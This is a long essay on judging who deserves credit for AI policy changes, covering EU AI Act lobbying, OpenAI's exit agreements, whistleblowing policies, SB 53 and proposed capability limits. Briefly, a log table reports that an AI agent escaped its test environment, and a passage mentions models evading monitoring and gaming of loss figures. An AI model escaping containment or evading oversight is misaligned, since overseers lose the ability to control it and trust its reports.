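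There is more direct evidence about a rule that helps determine which systems need a rights assessment. In 2023 the European AI & Society Fund reported that lobbyists wanted companies to decide for themselves whether their systems were high-risk. The final Act lets companies do this under certain conditions, even for systems used in high-risk areas. Systems that avoid the high-risk label don't need a rights assessment. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine groups, calls this exemption "a huge victory for industry lobbyists". The groups know the negotiations well and have no obvious reason to invent a defeat, but they do have a reason to make their opponents look powerful. This evidence makes it plausible that industry lobbying contributed to the exemption. A lobbyist's draft that contained the exemption and predated the official draft could document that contribution.

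### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, before most of the Act's high-risk duties had started, the Commission proposed amending it through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which it presented as simplification. The European AI Forum, an industry association, welcomed the draft in terms that resemble the Fund's, writing in *Digital Omnibus strengthens European AI companies* (2025) that it "includes many of the proposals we called for", among them later deadlines for high-risk systems.

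A harvester should treat this claim like any other claimant's. It is somewhat stronger than the Fund's claims because the losing side agrees that industry pressure mattered. But the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives another reason for the change: technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Some governments also wanted a delay. In the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), which collects governments' written comments from February, Denmark argued that extending the deadlines should remain the main aim. The Commission might have proposed a delay even if no company had asked for one.

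The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start. Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rights assessment is one of the postponed duties. According to EDRi, systems already on the market by 2 December 2027 may escape the full duties unless someone substantially modifies them, which gives companies a reason to launch early.

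The grantees' clearest gain in the Act's text therefore does not yet bind anyone. ECNL's *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* (2024), which presents a study the Fund commissioned, had warned that implementation and enforcement would determine whether the Act had any practical effect. A harvester should keep the original outcome, since the duty is still law, but add the new date and lower the outcome's significance until somebody has to comply. The bans on emotion recognition at work and on live facial recognition by police were less affected, because they had applied since February 2025 and the Omnibus left them in place.

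#### A new ban

The Omnibus also added bans on "nudification" apps, which make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans take effect on 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

The governments' comments are useful because they document Spain's part in the Council's discussions and come from people the Fund's summary left out. Belgium refers to "the Spanish proposal" for a new prohibition, and Slovenia supports "Spain's efforts". Finland objected that new bans would delay the whole package. The Parliament also pushed for the ban. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* quotes Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's two negotiators, calling the ban a key part of the Parliament's mandate.

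Two grantees of the European AI & Society Fund, Glitch and the European Network Against Racism, had worked on sexual deepfakes of Black women years earlier. Yet the Fund's *Standing up for safeguards* (2026) connects the ban to a scandal over sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot Grok, and claims no credit for its grantees. Funders have an incentive to report their grantees' influence, so the omission is slight evidence that the grantees did not contribute to the ban.

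The new prohibitions and the delayed rules protect different people from different harms, so a simple count would wrongly suggest that the prohibitions offset the delay. A ban on nudification does not help a job applicant whom a faulty system has rejected. EDRi and its partners also agreed that the abuse was severe but feared that the ban's wording could affect sex workers, consensual adult content and security research. A harvester who recorded the ban as a plain success for civil society would be ignoring these concerns.

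### Crediting a loss that was prevented

The campaigners' first demand on the Omnibus was that the Commission not reopen the Act. More than 133 organisations and experts made this demand, according to EDRi's *Open Letter Safeguard AI Act* (2026). They failed, but they can claim that the final changes did less damage than the Commission's proposal would have.

The best-recorded example concerns companies that use the exemption to declare their own systems not high-risk. Under the 2024 Act, they had to register those systems in a public database. The Commission proposed to abolish this duty. A letter with 60 signatories, which EDRi's *AI Omnibus* describes, asked lawmakers to reject the change, and the final law kept a weaker version of the duty:

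| | 2024 Act | Commission's proposal, 2025 | Final law, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company must register the system publicly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Entry gives the reasons for the exemption | Yes | No | No |
| Entry lists the countries where the system is sold | Yes | No | No |
| Company must keep a written assessment for authorities | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Compared with the proposal, the public gained a register, but compared with the Act as it stood, it lost the information that would have made the register most useful. An honest outcome description has to include both comparisons, because a claimant will prefer the first and a critic the second. EDRi and its partners were stricter with themselves than many claimants. They wrote that civil society had "pushed hard", but urged politicians not to present "limited damage control as victories".

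Harvesters accept a dropped plan as an outcome, but they need proof that somebody planned it, because otherwise a group could take credit for defeating anything it had feared. Here the Commission's published draft is enough proof, but the threat to the rights assessment is harder to establish. EDRi cites industry pressure to remove or replace the assessment, and a harvester would want to see a letter or draft amendment to that effect.

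A harvester next needs to find out who changed course and when. EDRi writes that the Commission's idea did not survive the final negotiations between the institutions, which ended in May 2026. But the Council's working draft had already restored registration by 18 February. Any influence on that draft must have come earlier, so the harvester should first ask the officials who wrote it whether they had seen the letter or heard the same argument elsewhere.

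Those officials had their own reasons to support registration. Their draft described it as crucial for market surveillance, which national authorities carry out. Ireland welcomed the return of the duty to register and wanted the register to show where each system was in use. Sweden wanted to go further than the Commission and abolish the written assessment too. Governments disagreed in their comments, so the result was not inevitable, but the comments don't mention the campaigners. In March the European AI & Society Fund described the likely survival of registration as an early sign that advocacy was working. Registration did survive, but that doesn't show that advocacy was the cause.

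| Claimed contribution | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The coalition helped to put rights assessments in the Parliament's text | Plausible | The demand came first, but an EU agency had recommended the same thing |
| Access Now and EDRi helped to bring about the Parliament's biometric ban | Plausible | Benifei's credit is second-hand and concerns the debate more than the vote |
| Industry obtained the delay to high-risk duties | Plausible | Companies asked for it and critics agree, but standards were late |
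| Spain brought the nudification ban into the Council's talks | Documented and substantiated | Belgium and Slovenia attributed the proposal to Spain in writing |
| Campaigners saved the registration duty | Plausible | They opposed its deletion, but governments had their own reasons to keep it |

Even if the campaign's contribution were documented, it would still be unclear how much preventing the loss was worth. Suppose the deletion had a 60 per cent chance of becoming law without the campaign and a 40 per cent chance with it. A funder could then value the campaign's 20-point reduction in risk at a fifth of the difference between the weaker register and none. The campaign would deserve the same credit if lawmakers had passed the deletion anyway. These probabilities are invented, and a harvest cannot supply real ones, but they show why it is risky to reward groups only when a threat disappears.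 Groups would then do best by campaigning against proposals that were going to fail anyway, including any that the Commission had put in its draft only to concede in negotiations.

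## OpenAI drops its restrictive exit agreements

OpenAI withdrew the harshest terms of its exit agreements within six days of the first press report about them. Few other causes could have intervened in that time, so a harvester can be more confident about what produced this change than about what influenced the AI Act, which took about three years to become law and was lobbied on by more than a hundred groups.

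OpenAI employees often receive most of their pay as equity, a stake in the company that becomes theirs, or "vests", over time. When they left, they received an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, a promise never to criticise the company. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Kelsey Piper, 2024) reported that anyone who refused to sign could lose vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars. People who signed could not acknowledge that the agreement existed.

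### Six days in May 2024

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 May | The news site Vox published Piper's article. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so |
| 18 May | Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised, admitted that the provision existed and said the company was changing its paperwork |
| 22 May | Vox published company documents. OpenAI said it was removing the clauses and releasing former employees from them |
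| 23 May | OpenAI wrote to former employees |

Vox obtained a letter from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, that gave departing staff 60 days to sign an exit agreement if they wanted to keep their vested equity. Altman said he had not known about the provision, but his signature was on a holding company's incorporation papers, which gave OpenAI broad powers to take equity back. In two cases the exit paperwork expired after only seven days.

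If a harvester were evaluating Vox's reporting, the outcome description might read:

On 23 May 2024 OpenAI wrote to former employees, promising not to cancel their vested equity and releasing most of them from non-disparagement clauses. It also removed the clauses from its standard exit paperwork. This was significant because, since 2019, people leaving OpenAI had risked losing equity if they refused to give up their right to criticise it. Vox contributed to the change by describing the terms on 17 May and publishing documents containing them on 22 May. Others contributed too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, refused to sign and said so publicly, other former employees gave Vox documents, and current employees questioned executives. OpenAI said its own team had noticed the provision about a month earlier.

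The description uses the word "most" because OpenAI kept non-disparagement clauses that bound both sides. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company had released "a majority" of past employees. OpenAI also kept its leverage over share sales. Its shares do not trade publicly, so staff can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale. It had told one former employee that he would be excluded from future sales unless he signed. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell and that OpenAI did not expect this to change, but stopped short of promising it.

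### What made OpenAI act

The reporting came before the release, so it passes the hoop test of timing. The main rival explanation is that OpenAI might have changed the agreements that spring even without press coverage. This is based on the company's own account, in which Kwon told staff that "the team did catch this ~month ago".

How much the timing proves depends on how soon OpenAI would have acted anyway. Suppose that, if the article did contribute, there was a 60 per cent chance of a release within a week. Suppose also that, without the article, the release was equally likely to come in any week of some longer period. Starting from an even chance that the article contributed, these invented figures give:

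| OpenAI would otherwise have acted within | Chance of acting that week by coincidence | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the article contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 0.4% | 156 | 99% |
| Six months | 4% | 16 | 94% |
| Four weeks | 25% | 2.4 | 71% |

A draft of the new paperwork from before 17 May would therefore be very useful to a harvester. If that draft was nearly finished, the short delay is much weaker evidence than it seems.

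The scope of the change is better evidence of the reporting's influence than its timing is. New paperwork alone would have protected only people who left later. On 18 May Altman invited worried former employees to contact him, but he did not release them all. OpenAI announced the general release four days later, after more criticism and around the time Vox published the documents. If the company had already planned to release everyone, it had a strong reason to say so in its first replies. This is close to smoking-gun evidence that the reporting contributed to the release, but not that OpenAI would otherwise have kept the clauses in its paperwork.

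The executives' public admission is valuable because they had an incentive to deny that the provision existed. It confirms what OpenAI changed, but neither Altman nor Kwon credited Vox for the decision, so Vox's contribution is documented but not substantiated.

The former employees' part is easier to establish. Piper wrote that they had given Vox documents, and named Kokotajlo as someone who had given up his equity rather than sign. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, puts the amount he risked at about $2 million, or 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Piper's account documents and substantiates the former employees' contribution to the reporting, because she knew first-hand what they had supplied and had little reason to invent it. Vox also described a former employee who declined the first agreement and hired a lawyer. A harvest that named only Kokotajlo would leave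 such people out.

Pressure from current staff is a plausible cause but harder to confirm. They had their own money at stake, because they would face the same agreement when they left. Vox's sources described a "firestorm" inside the company, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reported that Altman, Kwon and another executive answered questions about the clauses at a staff meeting on 22 May. But OpenAI told employees about the release the same day, so the executives may have made the decision before the meeting. Even if staff pressure was decisive, the reporting would still be a cause, because the article had set off much of that pressure.

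The release also made the case easier to investigate, because many people who could confirm what had happened were now free to talk. In April 2025 twelve former employees asked a court to hear their views in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). One of them, Todor Markov, accused Altman of lying to staff about how much he had known about the exit agreements. Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, but had much of his savings in OpenAI equity and expected to lose money if Musk won. The filing does not prove that the release enabled all twelve to speak, since one of them, Kokotajlo, had never signed an exit agreement.

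### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI's message, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter. Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) asked companies to accept four principles:

- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no retaliation through vested pay;
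- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body;
- freedom to raise concerns publicly if trade secrets stay protected;
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The letter came too late to have caused the release, but the dispute over the exit agreements clearly shaped the letter. Its first principle covers both parts of OpenAI's old terms, the ban on criticism and the threat to vested equity. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes a *New York Times* report in which the group complained specifically about those agreements. However, the signatories may already have been planning a letter about other concerns.

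In July 2024, Anthropic also publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Given the timing, OpenAI's embarrassment could plausibly have contributed. An Anthropic executive could say whether the company had begun reviewing its clauses before May.

### Campaigns for published policies

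A whistleblowing policy tells staff how to report a danger or wrongdoing and how the company will protect them. OpenAI (2024) published its first in October, five months after the dispute over its exit agreements. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI, 2025) attributes the publication to the revelations about those agreements. But Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes a second dispute that July, when insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before talking to regulators, which OpenAI denied. Either dispute could have been enough to prompt the publication, so the contribution of the exit agreements is only plausible.

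In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign asking other companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. One company, which AIWI has not named, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. Anthropic published a policy in December, but it covers only suspected breaches of its frontier safety policy (AIWI, *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy*, 2025). AIWI's public and private lobbying of companies may have helped, but Anthropic also had other reasons to publish. The European Union's code of practice lists publishing such a policy as an example of a healthy risk culture, and California's new law was about to take effect.

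OpenAI's revised policy of January 2026 is a better test of the campaign's influence, because AIWI had sent the company an assessment of the old policy. According to a press report reproduced by AIWI, OpenAI fully or partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But AIWI also reported that OpenAI had told it the revision was under way before the assessment arrived. The changes are therefore weaker evidence of AIWI's influence than they first appear, and AIWI had no reason to disclose the timing unless it was trying to be fair.

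Any competent compliance lawyer could also have made many of the recommendations. The new policy links to California's attorney general, which suggests that OpenAI had the state's law in mind. It is plausible that the assessment contributed, and a harvester could test this by comparing OpenAI's drafts from before and after it received the assessment.

### Whistleblower protection in SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, protects staff who report violations of the law or specific, substantial dangers to the public. This partly addresses the complaint in the open letter that ordinary whistleblower protections cover only illegal activity, when many AI risks are not yet illegal.

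The similarity is not enough to show influence. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, also contained whistleblower protections. Its drafts are public, so a harvester could check whether they included those protections before 17 May 2024. If they did, the dispute over exit agreements cannot have prompted the protections, though it may have helped keep them in later bills. AIWI admires Kokotajlo and would have reason to credit him, but it calls the direct link between his case and later policy "unknown".

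Companies' objections may have pushed the law in the opposite direction, towards narrower whistleblower protections. Transformer reports that SB 53 covers fewer workers than SB 1047 and sets a higher threshold for what they can disclose. Anthropic had criticised SB 1047's whistleblower provisions while supporting the bill, and The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws with such protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, and its *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) lists whistleblower protections among the law's merits.

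A chain of influence like this becomes less certain with each link. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the dispute shaped the letter, a 50 per cent chance that the letter then reached and persuaded the people drafting SB 53, and a 50 per cent chance that this affected the text. The chance that all three happened is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or less than a quarter, even though no single link is unlikely. The dispute could still have influenced the bill by another route, such as press coverage that reached legislators.

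| Claimed contribution | Time from first article to change | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vox's reporting contributed to the release of former employees | 6 days | Documented | OpenAI went well beyond its first response as coverage continued |
| Former employees made the reporting possible | – | Documented and substantiated | Piper described what they had supplied |
| Staff pressure contributed to the release | 6 days | Plausible | Executives faced questions but may already have decided |
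| The dispute shaped the "right to warn" letter | 18 days | Documented | The first principle addresses OpenAI's old terms |
| The dispute led Anthropic to renounce similar clauses | 2 months | Plausible | Only the timing and subject support it |
| The dispute led OpenAI to publish a policy | 5 months | Plausible | A second dispute came in between |
| The dispute and the letter contributed to SB 53's protections | 16 months | Plausible | The aims are similar, but no drafter has credited either |
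| AIWI's campaign led Anthropic to publish a policy | 19 months | Plausible | European guidance and California's law gave it other reasons |
| AIWI's assessment shaped OpenAI's revised policy | 20 months | Plausible | OpenAI said it had already begun the revision |

The links described as "plausible" here vary widely in strength. The exit agreements probably influenced OpenAI's first published policy, but their influence on SB 53 is little more than a reasonable guess.

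### Do staff use the new channels?

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers serious health and safety risks as well as breaches of law or company policy. It offers anonymous reporting and forbids retaliation. When AIWI reviewed it, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published their policies, so outsiders could not check whether those were as good.

Legal protection has grown too. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and whistleblower protection under the EU's AI Act begins in August 2026, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. The EU opened a secure reporting tool in November 2025. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill in May 2025, but that December Transformer judged it unlikely to pass soon.

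There is little evidence that staff use the companies' channels. AIWI's *AI Companies* finds that none of the six developers it rates publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to them. AIWI's interviews suggest that many insiders do not know or understand their company's system. One said that even asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using them. AIWI gives no figures for these interviews, and people who distrust their employer may be more willing to talk to a whistleblower charity.

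Staff are disclosing concerns. AIWI counted more anonymous disclosures about AI in one year than named cases in nearly a decade. This is poor evidence that the new policies work, because the count is not limited to reports made through company channels. People may also be going to outsiders because they do not trust those channels, and staying anonymous because they still fear retaliation.

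## Running a harvest across AI developers, governments and researchers

Based on public documents, most of the claims in the five AI cases are only "plausible". To settle them, a harvester would have to interview people inside companies and governments, and would need a funder who wanted the answers.

### A decision to make and a closing date

A hypothetical foundation has spent $15 million since 2024 on twelve groups trying to change how AI companies and governments handle dangerous models. Its grants committee will meet in September 2027 to decide which of the twelve grants to renew. The committee is the harvest user, so the findings must be ready before that meeting.

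*AI4D Africa Mid-Term Evaluation* (2023) is a real brief of this kind. It is a call for bids from IDRC, the Canadian research centre that published the Outcome Mapping handbook, to evaluate a programme on responsible AI in Africa worth 20 million Canadian dollars. The brief named who would use the findings and for what, including deciding whether to refinance the programme. It suggested one overarching question and six others, which IDRC expected the evaluators to narrow down. Only one of the seven was directly about whether the programme was influencing AI policy.

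The invented foundation could manage with three questions:

1. Which safety rules and practices did frontier developers and governments adopt, weaken or abandon?
2. Which of these changes did the grantees influence, and how?
3. What did the grantees try to change without success?

The harvest would cover changes that happened between January 2024 and December 2026, though a grantee's contribution to a change could have come earlier. Three years is long enough to include some promises that were made and then withdrawn. The harvester would check the status of every change at the end of that period and again in August 2027, just before the committee meets.

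### List the changes before asking for claims

The harvester starts by compiling a list without consulting the grantees, using METR's index of frontier safety policies, AIWI's ratings of whistleblowing policies, companies' revision logs and legislative records. Each entry states who did what and when, but not who deserves credit. The list also includes bills that failed, proposals that companies ignored and promises that they withdrew.

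Only then does the harvester contact the grantees, and asks each to mark every entry it worked on before asking which ones it influenced. Suppose the list has 120 entries, of which 15 are still undecided. The other 105 might divide like this:

| | Adopted and still in force | Weakened, withdrawn, stalled or rejected | Share in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one grantee worked on it | 28 | 22 | 56% |
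| No grantee worked on it | 32 | 23 | 58% |

An ordinary harvest would report only the 28 successes. With the list, the committee also learns about the 22 failures, and that changes survived about as often when no grantee was involved. The grantees may still have made a difference, because they may have taken on harder cases, but the committee can no longer treat the 28 successes alone as evidence that they did.

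The list reduces the denominator problem but doesn't solve it, because it counts public proposals rather than attempts. It will not include a risky project that a company quietly dropped after a private briefing, or a campaign that failed before any legislator had drafted a bill. The trackers also have gaps and their own interests. METR, for example, claims some credit for the policies it counts.

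The grantees' original applications can fill part of the gap, since each group had to write down what it intended to change before it knew the result. But some groups will have abandoned those plans for good reasons, so the harvester must take care not to score them against the plans.

### How many cases and how many people

Nobody could investigate all 120 entries properly. A workable plan might be:

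| Part of the list | Entries | Investigated | How the harvester chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 60 | 15 | At random |
| Weakened or withdrawn | 20 | 10 | At random |
| Stalled or rejected | 25 | 10 | At random |
| Undecided | 15 | 0 | Logs them and returns later |
| Each grantee's most important claim | 12 | 12 | Takes all of them |

That makes 47 cases, or fewer if some of the grantees' claims also come up in the random draw. For each case the harvester invites six people to be interviewed: two who worked for the company or public body when it made the decision, two who opposed the change or competed with the claimant, one journalist or official who followed it, and one person nominated by the claimant. The interviewer asks what changed and why before naming any grantee. If half of the 282 invitations are accepted, there will be about 141 interviews.

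The work might take the harvester about 1,030 hours:

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Compiling 120 entries, at 1.5 hours each | 180 |
| Agreeing descriptions with 12 grantees, at Oxfam Novib's average of 11.5 hours | 138 |
| Preparing, holding and writing up 141 interviews, at 4 hours each | 564 |
| Analysis and meetings with the committee | 150 |
| **Total** | **1,032** |

At $100 an hour this comes to about $103,000, or 0.7 per cent of the grants. The grantees would also spend time on the harvest, and some might spend several times as long on their descriptions as the harvester does.

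The samples are small, so the percentages will be rough. If a grantee had contributed to nine of the 15 sampled changes in force, the best estimate for all 60 changes would be 60 per cent, but the true figure could easily lie anywhere between 38 and 82 per cent. Doubling the sample to 30 would narrow the margin of error from about 22 percentage points to 13, but would take about 180 more hours of interviews. An overall percentage must also weight each part of the list by its size, because the plan samples half of the withdrawn changes but only a quarter of those in force. It must exclude the twelve hand-picked claims.

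### Confidentiality

Many of the best informants have signed agreements not to discuss unreleased models or internal decisions. A harvester can often ask for a narrower fact, such as the date of a meeting or whether a draft already existed by then. If even that is secret, an outsider trusted by both sides could read the draft and report only whether it contained the grantee's wording. The company's lawyers will want to approve this arrangement, which costs money and takes weeks. The public also has to trust an outsider it cannot question, so such findings should be labelled separately, perhaps as "confirmed in confidence".

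Leaving out names is often not enough to hide who a source is. If only four people attended a meeting, calling one of them "an employee who was present" gives little protection. The harvester may have to report several cases together, which removes details that other groups could have learned from. IDRC also required evaluators to let participants withdraw their consent at any time without penalty. In a field this small, one withdrawal in the last week of a harvest could remove the only witness to a decision.

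Outside evaluators working inside AI companies may eventually help with a harvest. Anthropic announced plans in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key measurements. They could tell a harvester whether a promised practice exists, but they would probably know less about who persuaded the company to adopt it.

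### Shared funders, reputations and rival claims

People in AI safety often move between the organisations that a harvester would want to compare. Jade Leung went from OpenAI to the British government's institute, and Holden Karnofsky from work with ARC Evals to Anthropic. Many groups also depend on the same few funders. Two witnesses who look independent may therefore not be. Suppose each is three times as likely to confirm a true claim as a false one, and the claim starts with a 50 per cent chance of being true. If the witnesses are independent, their agreement raises that chance to 90 per cent, but if both heard the story from the same colleague, it rises only to 75 per cent because the second witness adds no evidence.

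The harvester can ask every informant to list their employers and funders over the past five years, and count people who share an employer or funder as one witness. Some informants will find this intrusive and refuse. Inviting opponents and journalists adds people with other loyalties, though they usually know less about what happened in the meetings. When people have changed jobs, the outcome description should record where each of them worked when they acted. The foundation must also decide in advance whether a grantee gets credit when someone it trained later rewrites a company's policy. A generous rule would reward grantees for choosing people who would have succeeded anyway.

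The harvester's independence is harder to secure because the foundation pays the harvester. An evaluator from outside the field has fewer friends in it but needs months to learn which changes matter. Pairing an outsider with a specialist is a reasonable compromise, but it roughly doubles the cost of any interview they both attend.

Companies get good publicity as soon as they make a safety promise, so the harvester should look for evidence that they gave something up to keep it, such as a delayed release or computing power used for monitoring. The harvester should also ask the staff who had to comply. This evidence may take a year to appear, and it favours companies that publish a lot over equally careful ones that publish little.

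When four grantees claim credit for the same clause in a law, the harvester should take their accounts separately and then write a single description for all four to correct. Each group can say which draft or meeting it was responsible for and dispute the others' claims. The foundation counts the clause once, however many grantees helped. This process might take three more hours per group, and could damage relations between campaigners who need one another the following year.

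### Log a proposal before anyone knows the result

All of this reconstructs past events after people know how they turned out. A harvester can avoid some hindsight bias by recording a proposal before its outcome is known. OpenAI made a suitable proposal in November 2026.

Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), a Bloomberg story of 23 November, reported that Jakub Pachocki wanted AI companies to adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower is better. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they wanted developers to show that they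 had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, but did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

A log entry could look like this:

| Item | Entry dated 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Developers agree on limits to AI capability and pass each one only with adequate safeguards |
| Counts as adoption | OpenAI and at least one competitor publish the same measurable limit and promise not to cross it until they meet a stated condition |
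| Does not count | Speeches in favour, or an agreement to hold talks |
| Stronger result | A developer delays a model because of the limit |
| Influences already at work | Dario Amodei's call to pace the frontier; Altman's speech to the UN Security Council in September; an appeal in July by 1,134 staff of AI companies; OpenAI's pause in September after an agent escaped its test environment |
| Next checks | June and December 2027 |

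The definition of adoption is the most useful line because it stops a claimant from later counting a friendly speech as success. The influences matter too. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from Pachocki's essay that links to Amodei's, so if Anthropic adopts a limit in 2027, OpenAI could not fairly claim to have given its competitor the idea of pacing.

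Anthropic's reply on 4 December already contains an outcome. Kaplan published Anthropic's own record of pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) and described this as "responding in kind" to Pachocki. Kaplan had no obvious reason to credit a competitor falsely, so OpenAI's contribution to the disclosure is documented and substantiated. Public comparison may also have contributed, since Daniel Kokotajlo had thanked OpenAI for its figures with the remark "More than Anthropic did!" The disclosure is still well short of adoption as defined in the log.

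Kaplan also objected to relying on loss alone, because it doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good answers. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan added that a company could deliberately worsen its loss figure without weakening the model, and that a cap would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

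These objections belong in the log because they affect how much adoption would achieve. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that models with the same perplexity have improved 52 per cent as fast as the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If that held for the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. A harvester who finds in 2027 that every company has adopted the cap should therefore not record that the companies have stopped the race.

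Ten informed people could also estimate in writing the probability of adoption by December 2027, with and without a particular group's campaign. These would be guesses, but nobody could adjust them afterwards. Grantees could file dated notes on whom they plan to approach, which the harvester could compare with their later claims. A leaked note might ruin a lobbying plan, so some groups will refuse to file them. Logging forty proposals a year at two hours each would take the harvester 80 hours a year and give the foundation a real denominator, at least for public proposals.

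### What AI can take over

Causal Map's *KLAR Outcome Harvesting AI pilot (DEZIM)* (2025) summarises a trial in a German programme called KLAR!, in which an AI interviewed people about outcomes. The organisers invited 39 people and 19 responded. The interviews produced 38 outcome statements, of which six met the SMART criteria (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound). The organisers kept the other 32 as leads.

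Six out of 38 is a yield of 16 per cent. In the disaster-reduction network's harvest, only about 12 per cent of the reported changes counted as outcomes. The criteria differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a low yield is evidently not unique to AI interviewers.

People also did much of the work in the KLAR! trial. Respondents could check a summary of their outcomes during the interview. The AI then drafted a table from the transcripts, with short quotations and page references, and staff checked its accuracy and merged duplicates. Causal Map notes that conducting more interviews this way only moves the bottleneck to the analysis, unless someone has planned for the analysis too.

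If a harvester uses a commercial model to transcribe an interview with a frustrated OpenAI employee, a copy of the interview may end up on the servers of OpenAI or one of its competitors. The KLAR! team recommended recording where data goes and keeping it on European servers where possible. For confidential interviews, harvesters would do better to run an open model on their own machines, even if that model is somewhat weaker.

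AI may be better suited to analysis. In *Strengthening Outcome Harvesting Analysis with AI-Assisted Causal Mapping*, Britt, Powell and Caldas Cabral (2026) tried software that reads text and maps which events people say caused which others. Heather Britt, co-author of the 2012 guide to outcome harvesting, supplied data from a girls' education project whose evaluators had interviewed 49 change agents and drafted 103 outcome descriptions. The team mapped the 13 descriptions about community support. The map connected outcomes that a table would have listed separately, such as local leaders persuading parents to take part and parents then helping children learn at home. The team also found contributors it had not expected, including ministry officials.

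The trial was small, and its co-authors include specialists in the software. Britt and colleagues also found that mapping the finished descriptions gave more accurate results than mapping the raw transcripts, and needed less correction. For AI policy, such a map might show which voluntary promises people believe led to which laws. But each arrow records only that somebody claimed a connection, so an exaggeration repeated by four grantees would appear four times.

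Practitioners want people to make the decisions. Scheers would let AI suggest possible informants and flag inconsistencies, but thinks people should talk to the informants, judge their credibility and decide what counts as an outcome. Scheers lists "Using AI to avoid talking to people" as one misuse. Causal Map makes the software but would still limit AI's role in the analysis to sorting outcomes by objective and finding objectives that have no related outcomes. It has not yet tested that design.

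Even if AI compiled the whole list unaided, the harvester would save only 180 of the 1,032 hours in the invented harvest. Interviews take up more than half of the total.

### Should a harvest decide who gets the money?

Supporters value harvests because they find outcomes nobody planned. A funder that had paid for work on the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act would not have thought to look for phrases from the draft in a Californian law. Scheers also argues that harvests help organisations change course while a programme is still running, which an impact estimate delivered three years later cannot do.

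Critics reply that a funder choosing between two groups needs to know how much more each extra dollar will achieve, and that counting outcomes can mislead. Suppose one group spent $500,000 and contributed to five new policies, while another spent $2 million and contributed to one. By that count, the first looks twenty times as efficient. But if it raised the chance of each policy by only two percentage points, it produced a tenth of an extra policy, at $5 million per policy. If the second raised the chance of its policy by 50 points, it produced half a policy, at $4 million per policy. A harvest can establish that both groups contributed, but not how much each raised the chance of a policy.

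Even a good estimate of extra policies would not show whether they made anyone safer. People in the field disagree about whether some of its best-known work, such as training models on human feedback, has reduced or increased the danger. Karnofsky has said that his own work may turn out to have a negative effect overall. Neither supporters nor critics of harvesting have an answer to this. Estimating risk reduced per dollar requires the same judgement about whether a policy helps, as well as establishing that the policy exists and who brought it about.

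A dispute in 2026 showed how little public evidence funders have. An evaluator new to AI safety examined 17 programmes that train or place people in the field. These and similar programmes had received at least $70 million in total. None of the 17 had published a comparison with rejected applicants. Two reported the response rate of the survey behind their results, and one reported a full cost per outcome.

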